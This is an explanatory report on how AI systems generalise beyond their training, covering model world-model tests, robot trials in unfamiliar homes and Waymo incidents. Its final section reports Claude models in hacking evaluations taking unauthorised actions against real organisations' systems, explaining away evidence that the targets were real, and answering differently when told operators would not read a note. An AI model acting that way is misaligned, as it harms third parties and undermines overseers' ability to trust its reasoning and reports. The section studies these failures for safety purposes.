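In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Cory Paik and colleagues tested what language models know about colour. They asked people about the colours of 521 common objects, then compared the answers with how often texts mention each colour and with language models' predictions. The colours mentioned in text were often unrepresentative because of reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what is obvious. Text-only models' predictions were closer to the text than to people's answers. Models also trained on pictures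 matched people's answers better.

A model that has learned the usual colours of objects can fail to notice an unusual one. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models on images that contradict common sense, and most scored only around 30% on the colours of objects. The models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer versions have replaced.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues ask a more general question: does a model that predicts accurately also have a coherent picture of what it is predicting? In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Almost every turn the models proposed was legal. The researchers then checked two things that a driver with a correct map would get right:

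- If two routes lead to the same junction, the same onward journeys should be possible after both.
- If they lead to different junctions, the model should recognise that some onward journeys are possible from only one of them.

The models often failed these checks. A map reconstructed from one model's routes included streets that do not exist and could not physically be built. In another test, the researchers forced detours by overriding about 1% of the turns, and a model trained on the shortest routes then completed only about two-thirds of its journeys. A model trained on random drives did much better, because its training covered many more of the possible routes through the city. Varied practice helped in a similar way in CoinRun, but here the model learned only from records of journeys, not from driving.

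In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is

$$F = G\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

for two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$, where $G$ is a constant. The model's predictions followed no such law. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got a nonsensical one that changed depending on which solar systems they used.

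Neither experiment used an internet-trained model for its main results, so they do not show that such models generally lack a coherent picture of the world. But they prove that near-perfect prediction does not guarantee one. This result is compatible with the theorem that agents that cope with many changes must have learned a causal model, because the taxi model trained on shortest routes did not cope with change.

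### Space, gaze and movement

Tests of physical and spatial understanding give mixed results. Bolya and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter language model using Meta's image network scored 82.7 on PerceptionTest, which asks questions about videos of everyday events. In *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), Gemini did much better than the other models at predicting what would happen next in a video, a task on which people scored 80%. But every model did badly at finding the right moment in a video (temporal frame retrieval), and more than half scored below chance.

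The models are often better at identifying things than at working out how they fit together. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 69 at selecting gifts, but no model scored above 12.5 at assembling building blocks. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people found the inconsistency in over 80% of scenes, while most models found it in 10–30%. Guessing would find it in about 8%. The models in that test were small or are now old.

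Familiar symbols make some spatial tasks easier for vision-language models. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini had to locate the filled cells of a grid. The models scored 34 to 54 points higher when text characters marked the cells than when the cells were coloured in, though the spatial problem was the same.

*Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that Gemini did nearly as well as people on geometry problems with shapes rotated by 90 degrees but much worse at other angles, while people did about equally well at all angles. The paper notes that teaching materials usually show shapes in standard orientations, whereas handling real objects gives practice with every angle.

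Judging where someone is looking is another everyday skill that people seldom need to write about. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) tests whether models can tell which of several objects a person in a photograph is looking at. With two objects, people were right 94% of the time, GPT-5.2 64% and the much older GPT-4o 65%. A specialised gaze model reached 78%, so the pictures contained information that the general models were not using.

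These weaknesses would make sense if models learn best what people describe in words. But none of these tests varied the training data, and the way the networks process images could also be responsible. The scores may be out of date, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since solved most of the games in ARC-AGI-3, many of which require spatial reasoning.

### Human records or the agent's own experience

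David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think better collections of human data will not be enough. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has used most of the high-quality data people have produced, and that imitating people cannot take it far beyond what people know. For instance, a model trained on the physics of 300 years ago would reason in Newton's terms, and could discover quantum mechanics only by testing its ideas against the world.

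They therefore want agents to learn continuously from the results of their own actions. They want the rewards to come from the environment, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, instead of from a person's opinion of the agent's plan. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

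The opposing view is that human records already contain much of the world's structure, even where nobody states it directly. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used a simple linear formula to estimate the latitude and longitude of cities and landmarks from the internal activity of a language model trained only on text.

Huh and colleagues (2024) found in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as language models and image models improve, they increasingly match in which things they represent as similar. The researchers suggest that both are approaching a shared model of reality. The match was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and they leave open whether that counts as strong alignment.

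The ObjectNet gap closed through better training on internet pictures, without any network handling physical objects, which supports the case for human records. The taxi experiment also supports it, because records of more varied journeys fixed much of the problem. The evidence on colour is less clear, because text alone gave a distorted account, but adding pictures, which are also human records, improved it.

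The Dollar Street results give more support to Silver and Sutton, because training on even 100 billion pictures left the income disparity almost unchanged. The planet experiment also supports them, since its model learned to predict orbits without learning what causes them. But neither study gave a model any experience of its own, so neither shows that experience would have solved the problem. Training on a few thousand well-chosen photographs might improve a model's Dollar Street results more than having a robot practise only in Californian kitchens.

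## Robots moved from simulation and training sites to unfamiliar places

To wash a glass, a robot has to recognise it when it is wet, reach for it, grip it and put it down safely. It usually learns these movements in a simulator or in a limited number of real rooms. Only trials in other rooms can show how much of this skill it retains there.

### Practising on many simulated floors

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach a simulated robot to walk. The robot weighs about 60 kilograms, so it presses on the floor with a force of roughly 600 newtons. When a foot pushes backwards to move the body forwards, it slips if the push is greater than

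$$\mu \times 600 \text{ newtons}$$

where $\mu$, the coefficient of friction, is higher for floors with more grip.

The developer sets the simulated floor's $\mu$ to 0.8, and the robot finds two ways of walking. A brisk walk pushes with 300 newtons and earns a return of 10, while a careful walk pushes with 100 newtons and earns 7. The robot therefore learns the brisk walk, which needs a $\mu$ of at least 0.5. On a polished real floor with a $\mu$ of 0.3, it falls over and earns nothing. This is a simple example of the simulation-to-reality gap, since the brisk walk never made the robot fall on the simulated floor.

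Domain randomisation changes the procedure:

1. Before each attempt, the simulator picks a new value of $\mu$ at random, say between 0.2 and 1.0.
2. The robot tries to walk without access to this value.
3. The training algorithm reinforces whatever earns the most on average across all the floors.

The brisk walk now ends in a fall on 37.5% of the floors and earns an average reward of 6.25. The careful walk still earns 7, so training favors it. A policy with memory can do better than either by starting carefully, sensing whether the foot slides, and then choosing the walk that suits the floor. If the careful start barely reduces the reward, this policy earns nearly 8.9 on average.

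A poorly chosen range can undo the benefit. If the developer draws $\mu$ from 0.4 to 1.0, the brisk walk causes a fall on only one floor in six and averages 8.3. The robot then learns the brisk walk again, even though it has fallen on slippery floors in training, because the algorithm maximises the average, not the worst case. A very wide range can instead make a robot without memory needlessly slow on good floors.

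Developers usually vary many quantities at once, such as limb weight, motor strength and sensor delay. This does not prepare the robot for conditions they forgot to include, such as a rug that slides when the robot steps on it.

### Why walking transfers better than hammering

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, used simulation to teach its robots to walk. Lee reports that it collected "years worth of simulated demonstrations in a few hours", and the real robot then walked without further adjustment.

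Figure has since used the method for whole-body balance and coordination. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a control system that the company released in January 2026. The system's lowest layer is a small neural network with 10 million parameters that sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this network by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation, to reproduce movements from over 1,000 hours of human motion recordings while keeping the robot balanced. The training used more than 200,000 parallel environments with extensive domain randomisation. The network then worked on real robots, where it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

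The network trained in the 200,000 environments receives joint positions and body motion but no camera images, so it learned nothing about kitchens. Two other networks interpret the scene and decide where the hands and feet should go.

In Figure's main demonstration of Helix 02, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without human help. The Decoder pointed out that Figure did not disclose an error rate or how many attempts the footage took. The dishes were plastic, and it was unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), Helix 02 relied on data from the places where it would later work. The robot's balance had therefore transferred from simulation to reality, but its household skills were still specific to particular rooms.

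Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, says walking is easier to simulate because "the floor doesn't do anything." A hammer's handle, by contrast, presses and rubs against the hand, and each blow changes how it sits there. Lee explains that even a slightly inaccurate simulator can teach a technique that fails with a real hammer. If the simulated handle has a little too much grip, the robot may learn to hold it loosely. The first real blow then twists the handle, the next one lands off-centre, and the handle twists further. Ropes, balloons and half-full glasses of wine are also hard to simulate.

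Robots have much more margin for error when moving around a room than when handling objects. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), gives the example of a robot that can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

Lee illustrates the problem with a video from a 2017 study of hammering. A hand trained by reinforcement learning alone gripped the hammer awkwardly, while one that also learned from human demonstrations held it more naturally. Both hands were simulated, so the video mainly shows that trial and error can find a strange solution even in simulation. It does not measure how much performance is lost in the move to a real robot.

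Some companies still rely on simulation for handling objects. SkildAI pretrains its models on huge numbers of simulations with many different robot bodies, and has shown a video of a robot putting earphones into their charging case. Rivière and Denain note that the company did not show the robot doing this with other objects or in other places. It is also impossible to tell from the video how much of the skill came from simulation.

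### Learning from demonstrations

Because physical contact is hard to simulate, most models for household robots learn mainly by imitation. A person steers the robot through a chore by remote control, and the model learns to predict the person's commands from the camera images. Many of these systems are vision-language-action models, which start from a network pretrained on pictures and text and add a part that produces motor commands.

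This is supervised training, without a reward. If a robot trained this way fails in an unfamiliar kitchen, that can be evidence about narrow training data, but not about reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning plays a supporting role by widening the range of situations in training. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops models for controlling robots, finds it fairly easy to get a model to complete a task some of the time but hard to make it reliable. A small mistake can put the robot in a position that the human demonstrators never got into, where it is likely to make a bigger one. Practice with rewards lets the robot encounter its own mistakes and learn to recover from them.

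### How success depends on the number of homes

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence released a model that could control robots with wheels and two arms to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the number of places where these mobile robots had collected training data. Performance in new homes rose steadily with the number of places. With about 100 places, the model performed nearly as well as one that had also trained in the test homes.

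The comparison model had been trained on the test homes and did only slightly better, so most of π0.5's remaining errors had causes other than unfamiliar surroundings. CoinRun agents needed thousands of levels to close most of their gap, but π0.5 had the advantage of also learning from web pictures and text, from other types of robot, and from fixed robot arms in many other homes. Its training data therefore covered well over 100 places.

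The company also trained versions of the model without some of these sources. The robots then did ordinary cleaning tasks, such as putting dishes in the sink, and a separate test in which they had to put particular objects into a drawer, including kinds that were missing from the robot data. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Training data | Cleaning tasks | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
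| All sources | 83 | 94 |
| Without web data | 82 | 74 |
| Without the company's older data from other robots | 67 | 49 |
| Without data from fixed arms in other homes | 57 | 31 |

Web data made almost no difference to the cleaning tasks but added 20 points in the test with unfamiliar objects, where it helped the robot identify what to pick up. It included objects that were absent from the robot recordings, even though the internet's record of the world may be selective. Data from robot arms fixed in place helped even more, although those robots could not move around a room.

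The rates are averages over the parts of each task, such as the share of objects that ended up in the right place, so a score of 83% does not mean the robot finished cleaning 83% of the rooms. The two columns come from different tasks, so the higher scores on unfamiliar objects do not mean that unfamiliar objects are easier.

Removing a source makes the training data smaller as well as less varied. In *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, April 2026), Ai, Amin and colleagues separated the two effects. They trained one version of a newer model without the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth, so both had the same amount of data. On short tasks for which the company had never collected data, the first version did much worse than the second, which did well. This is one of the clearest demonstrations in robotics that variety itself matters, although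 the researchers varied the tasks and not the homes.

More data was not always better. The researchers sorted demonstrations of laundry folding by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Without information about quality, a model could get worse as poorer demonstrations were added. Models trained with a label for each recording's speed and quality kept improving, and could then respond to a request for fast, high-quality work.

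### A different robot and reversed instructions

Ai and colleagues tested robots running π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the model's training data. The robots had to follow sequences of three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying items and wiping up spills. They did much better than robots running the company's two previous models.

Physical Intelligence also tested π0.7 on folding T-shirts with two UR5e industrial arms. The company had collected no laundry data with these arms, which are larger and heavier than the fixed pairs it had used for most of that data. π0.7 completed 80% of its attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced human operators, who had also never folded shirts with these arms, controlled them remotely and succeeded in 80.6% of their first attempts. When the researchers gave credit for partly finished shirts, the operators scored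 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%.

π0.7 did more than copy its training movements. Human operators of the small arms often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 had the UR5e grip the cloth from straight above, which suited the bigger arm better. π0.7 did best when a second model, pretrained on web images and video, supplied pictures of what the next stage of the task should look like.

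Ai and colleagues also tested whether the model had only learned what usually happens in a scene. In its training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the researchers asked for the reverse. They also asked for food to be moved from the microwave to the fridge, when all the recordings showed it going the other way. The earlier models struggled with both requests. π0.7 did far better, though it depended on the generated pictures for the microwave task.

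As in Langosco and colleagues' coin game, the training data fit two rules equally well. The coin agents could not receive instructions, but a user can sometimes correct a robot that understands language well enough.

Ai and colleagues report that success rates often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data but range from 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The new tasks may also be harder, so the difference does not precisely measure the generalisation gap.

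### The air fryer

In the best-known test of π0.7, a robot had to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations. When the robot got only a general instruction, it had a few false starts and completed only part of the task, according to Physical Intelligence. It succeeded when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato".

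The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step. Afterward, the robot could do the task without a coach about as well as with one, and nobody had needed to demonstrate the movements. Coaching would be a much easier way for a household to teach a robot than operating its arms by remote control.

The Decoder and Physical Intelligence disagree about how new the task was. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company found two episodes in its training data in which a robot closed an air fryer, as well as recordings from DROID, a public collection of robot data. In a DROID video, an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The Decoder considers this very close to loading a sweet potato, while the company calls the episodes "quite different"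 from what its mobile robot did. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain* reports only two relevant episodes in total, including the one with the bottle. It quotes Lucy Shi, one of the researchers, as saying, "It's very hard to track down where the knowledge is coming from."

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is so large and varied that they cannot be certain which tasks the model has seen. Related skills may appear in it under a different label or as an incidental part of another task. They argue that this kind of generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that the practical benefit is the same either way.

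That is true for someone who owns an air fryer. But if the robot depended on the recording with the bottle, it may fail with an appliance unlike anything in its data, and no one could tell this from the air fryer result. The shirt result is easier to interpret because the company knows which robot made each of its own recordings.

### Thirty homes in California

Figure ran a much larger trial in September 2026 with a new model, Helix 2.5. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, as its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced, and had robots work there without any new training. The robots used the beds, sofas and tables that were already in each home. Infobae gives the rules for success:

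| Task | Requirement | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Folding towels | All four corners of each towel within about an inch of one another | 3 minutes per towel |
| Making a bed | Pillows and both corners of the duvet in the top third of the bed, with the duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

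The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. Partly completed tasks counted as failures, as did attempts in which a person had to step in for safety. Figure set these rules in advance and, for each task, used the same version of the model in every home.

The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had trained the model on each of the three tasks at other sites. It had set aside the toys, towels and bedding before the experiments and checked that none of them appeared in the data for those tasks.

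Before this training, Helix 2.5 had learned from Index, a collection of videos in which people do ordinary work. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company pays people in 108 countries to record themselves cooking, cleaning, folding laundry or stocking shelves. They had uploaded over 16 million videos by the time Figure announced the project in August. Every 1,000 hours of recordings include 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. Paying people to record chores reduces reporting bias, but some selection bias remains because the contributors are people who have the app and choose to take part.

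### What the comparison isolates

Figure also tested a version of the model that had never trained on Index. It had the same design, training settings and data for the three tasks, but started from random weights. In blind evaluations, it succeeded in 9% of attempts, 47 points below the pretrained model. The difference must therefore come from pretraining on Index, which makes this the strongest evidence from real homes that broad experience helps a robot in unfamiliar places.

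The pretrained version was trained on more recordings, more kinds of task and more homes, and the experiment does not show which of these differences helped. Index also includes recordings of people making beds and folding laundry, so some of the pretraining was directly relevant to the test tasks. No test task made up more than 1.9% of Index, but even 1% of it would be a large amount of data by the standards of robotics.

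The comparison also doesn't show that videos of people are better than other kinds of pretraining. Helix 02 started from a network pretrained on pictures and text, as π0.5 did. A version of Helix 2.5 that started from such a network would have been a stronger baseline than one trained from scratch.

Both versions ran in unfamiliar homes, so the 47 points also don't measure a generalisation gap. A comparison with Helix 02 comes closer. Helix 2.5 used half as much task data and matched the success rate of an older Helix 02 policy, which had trained on the same task in the place where Figure tested it. Better pretraining apparently made up for not knowing the home, although the two models differ in other ways.

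In a separate experiment, Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest set eight times the size of the smallest. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting actions by a predictable amount. Figure used only the smaller runs to forecast the error of the largest, and missed by 0.54% of the range of errors across the runs. But predicting actions in recordings is easier than finishing a chore, and the experiment did not show how many more beds a robot would make after each doubling.

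All 30 homes were also in one wealthy region. Index includes recordings from 108 countries, so the robot may work elsewhere too, but the trial did not test this. Homes in poorer countries may be harder for it, as they were for the image-recognition systems that DeVries and colleagues tested. 爱范儿 adds that rented homes may lack some everyday mess, such as toy bricks on the carpet and charging cables between the sofa cushions.

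### How far this is from reliable use

A robot with a 56% success rate that tidied the living room every day would leave the job unfinished about three times a week. This does not mean that it handles nearly half the toys badly. If it has the same chance $p$ of dealing correctly with each of 14 toys, and the toys do not affect one another, its chance of finishing the room is

$$p^{14}$$

A $p$ of 96% gives a success rate of about 56%. To finish nine rooms out of ten, the robot would need a $p$ of 99.3%, which means cutting its error rate per toy to about a sixth. This calculation also shows why Figure's results look worse than those of Physical Intelligence, which gives credit for the completed parts of a task.

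A commercial robot would also face harder conditions. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* mentions children, pets, stairs, fragile objects and hot appliances. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. It also reports that Figure's competitor 1X plans to let owners of its home robot book a remote human expert for unfamiliar or complicated chores.

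Figure and Physical Intelligence ran all these trials themselves. Rivière and Denain independently reviewed published evidence but ran no trials. They found that most demonstrations used robots fine-tuned for one task in one setting, and that developers rarely tested them on new objects or in new places. The main exceptions were folding laundry and tidying bedrooms, largely because of Physical Intelligence's work in unfamiliar homes. The review appeared in February 2026, before π0.7 and Helix 2.5.

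The most reliable robots in the review work in places that tolerate errors or that their owners can control. Robots that travel through warehouses, inspect the seabed or deliver food are already in commercial use. Amazon's Vulcan picks items as different as books and bags of sweets from warehouse shelves, in an area closed to people. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse systems of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time.

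A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate. The company's robots later folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers. Napkins and towels are uniform, and a laundry can present them the same way each time. DYNA's 99.4% and Figure's 56% come from different tasks and scoring rules, so the difference cannot be attributed to unfamiliar homes. Measuring the effect of unfamiliar homes would require testing one robot on the same kinds of towel at its training site and in homes chosen by someone outside the company.

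## Failures of deployed systems in the real world

Driverless taxis operate on a much larger scale than household robots, and on public roads rather than in arranged tests. By July 2025, the cars of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 100 million miles. They have encountered floods, power cuts and closed roads. The records of their failures therefore include situations that few researchers would have thought to test, although they are harder to interpret than experimental results.

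### What an incident record can establish

A record of a failure proves that the failure can happen in ordinary use, but not how often it does. The expected number of recorded incidents is

$$N = m \times q \times r$$

where $m$ is the number of times the system met the situation, $q$ its chance of failing there and $r$ the chance that somebody records the failure. Twenty recorded incidents could mean that the cars failed in 10% of 200 encounters and somebody recorded every failure. They could also mean that the cars failed in 1% of 20,000 encounters and somebody recorded a tenth of the failures.

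Most records give only $N$. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating how Waymo's vehicles behave around school buses in October 2025 because of a single media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, says similar earlier incidents were likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database count the reports about each event, which measures publicity rather than how often such events happen.

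Establishing that narrow training caused a failure is even harder. The CoinRun researchers could do so because they trained otherwise identical agents on different numbers of levels, and no incident record contains such a comparison. A good investigation can at least find out whether the system failed to recognise the situation, recognised it and chose badly, or got bad help from people. A shortage of training examples is a more plausible explanation in the first case than in the other two.

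### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and past its left side while students were getting off. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that its lights and stop sign were not visible to the car. More training would not have made the sign visible, though it might have taught the car that a stopped school bus is usually picking up or dropping off students.

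Waymo gave a different explanation for a wider group of cases in a filing with the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had stopped or begun to stop for the buses. But Waymo had also designed them to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, so a car would drive on if its software determined that it was in the way. This rule predated the problem, which began with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior.

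Two design decisions therefore combined to cause the failure. Too few examples of stationary buses may have contributed to the wrong predictions, but the recall report does not describe how Waymo trained or tested the new method. The repair made staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of the way.

Waymo finished installing the repair on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. By mid-January the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year, according to School Transportation News.

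NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January in which a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has not yet determined the probable cause.

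The worker's mistake was an operating failure. But the software had evidently been uncertain about something common on a weekday morning, so a lack of training examples could also have contributed. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that it had worked with the school district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, which suggests it thought more examples would help. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus that morning. People were probably driving them, in which case inexperience with school buses hardly explains why they passed it.

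In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the repair had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency describes "a large number" of incidents without giving the total.

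Most of the incidents came after the repair, so the problem persisted, but the repair may still have helped. Waymo completed it only about nine weeks after widely deploying the faulty release. If the repair had halved the weekly number of incidents, 62.5% of all incidents in those nine weeks and the next 30 school weeks would still have come after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and the first known case in the recall report did not lead to a citation.

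### Power cuts, floods and closed roads

HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns* lists several other failures, which happened in less common situations. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, and its account of the January bus incident differs from the NTSB's, so its details may be unreliable.

In December 2025 a fire cut the power in parts of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. Dark traffic lights are rare, so the cars may have had little training with them. A power cut also affects many cars at once, and if they all request help from remote workers, as the car in Austin did, the workers may not be able to respond in time. The cars' logs could show whether the software misread the junctions or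 was waiting for a remote worker's response.

In San Antonio in April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road. Its software had detected that the water might be too deep, but the car only slowed down, so the failure was in how it responded to the danger. Waymo responded partly by removing roads with a high flood risk from its service area, which avoids the problem without teaching the cars to handle it.

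Waymo cars also entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks, in two of the company's operating areas. A single confusing sign is unlikely to explain so many cases in such a short time. It is unclear from these cases whether the software failed to recognise the closures or failed to act on them. In March, a self-driving car blocked an ambulance after a shooting in Austin (The Texas Tribune, 2026). That car, too, might have misunderstood the scene, or it might have had no rule for clearing the way.

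In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, after she got out of a stopped car. The Waymo hit her at about 17 miles per hour, where the speed limit was 25, and caused minor injuries. This incident has less to do with unfamiliarity, because any developer would expect children near schools. NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo was cautious enough.

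### Crash rates and simulated emergencies

Waymo's average safety record looks much better than this list suggests. The company told Fox 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. HeadTopics reports that the company also claims 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury. Both comparisons are the company's own, and such figures depend on which human drivers, roads and times of day they include.

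Even a perfectly fair average can hide a serious weakness. As an invented example, suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus and that people are equally likely to crash in any mile. A driverless car has a fifth of the human crash rate on ordinary miles but ten times the human rate near the buses. Its overall rate, as a fraction of the human rate, is

$$0.9999 \times 0.2 + 0.0001 \times 10 \approx 0.201$$

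so it has about 80% fewer crashes than people in total, despite being far more dangerous near school buses. In reality, Waymo's recall report says that the faulty behaviour caused no collisions, so it would not have appeared in crash rates at all. A low crash rate is a good reason to prefer the car for an ordinary journey. It is weak evidence about rare situations.

Developers can supplement rare events with simulated ones. If a fleet driving two million miles a week meets a flooded road once every 10 million miles, it records one example every five weeks. Developers can rebuild that recording in a simulator and vary the depth of the water, the light and the traffic behind, a form of domain randomisation around one event. They can then train the driving software on thousands of these variations, or use them to test each new release before it goes on the road.

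Simulation helps only with events that somebody has recorded or imagined, and only if the scoring is right. A simulator that penalised a car for obstructing a school bus, and gave no larger penalty for passing the stop arm, would have given an acceptable score to the behaviour that Waymo later had to correct.

Reinforcement learning can train driving software directly in such a simulator, with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning contributed to the school-bus failures. The recall report does not mention it, and engineers commonly use supervised learning on recorded traffic to train software that predicts what other road users will do. The failures show how a system made of learned software, fixed rules and remote workers can go wrong, but they are poor evidence about reinforcement learning.

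### Claude models on the real internet

In a second group of incidents, the models had certainly been trained with reinforcement learning. Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models with exercises in which a model has to find hidden information in a fictional company's network. In seven runs of these exercises, four Claude models gained access to the systems of real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products.

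Unlike most incident records, these include the number of runs the company searched. Anthropic found six of the seven incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, a rate of 0.004%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which had deliberately switched on internet access. In that test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The second rate is nearly 5,000 times the first because the models, exercises and opportunities were different, and neither is an estimate of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

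### From mistaken belief to biased reasoning

Anthropic first explained the incidents as honest mistakes. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, states that the models believed the real systems were part of the simulation. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. The report also notes that the newest of the three models then known to be involved had stopped when it recognised a real company.

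This account relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. In September, after more thorough tests, Anthropic concluded that it should not have inferred so much about the models' beliefs from their own statements.

In the most telling test, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the original run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest. The model could recognise the evidence, but during the task it usually explained it away.

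The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after committing to its harmful plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, the rate had fallen to about 15%, although the evidence that the systems were real had grown. Describing the question as a private note that the operators would not read raised the rate from 13% to 27%.

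Anthropic calls the first problem biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. It calls the second recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. Results from tools that examine a model's internal activity also gave some support for the change of view, but Anthropic considers these results weak.

The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission, because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional one. In replays, adding another sign that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate of action against the company from 69% to 23%, and a message from the operator cut it to zero.

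An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command for giving up did not work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

July's account included a model that stopped, but its behaviour was less reassuring than it first seemed. When the researchers replayed its run from the moment it recognised the real company, it backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The run Anthropic recorded was one of many possible runs, and it happened to go well.

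### Replaying the run with clearer evidence

Researchers tested whether Mythos 5 behaved as it did only because it was mistaken about its surroundings. If so, better evidence should have changed its behaviour. They replayed its run from two points, one before any harmful action and one just before it committed to its plan. They edited the preceding messages to make the surroundings look more real or more artificial, then let the model continue for five turns.

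At the later point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of replays without signs of reality and about 88% of replays with them. But it kept acting outside the test environment in about 45% of replays in both cases.

A completely explicit one-line statement that the system was on the public internet and was not a replica worked better. The model never continued on its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

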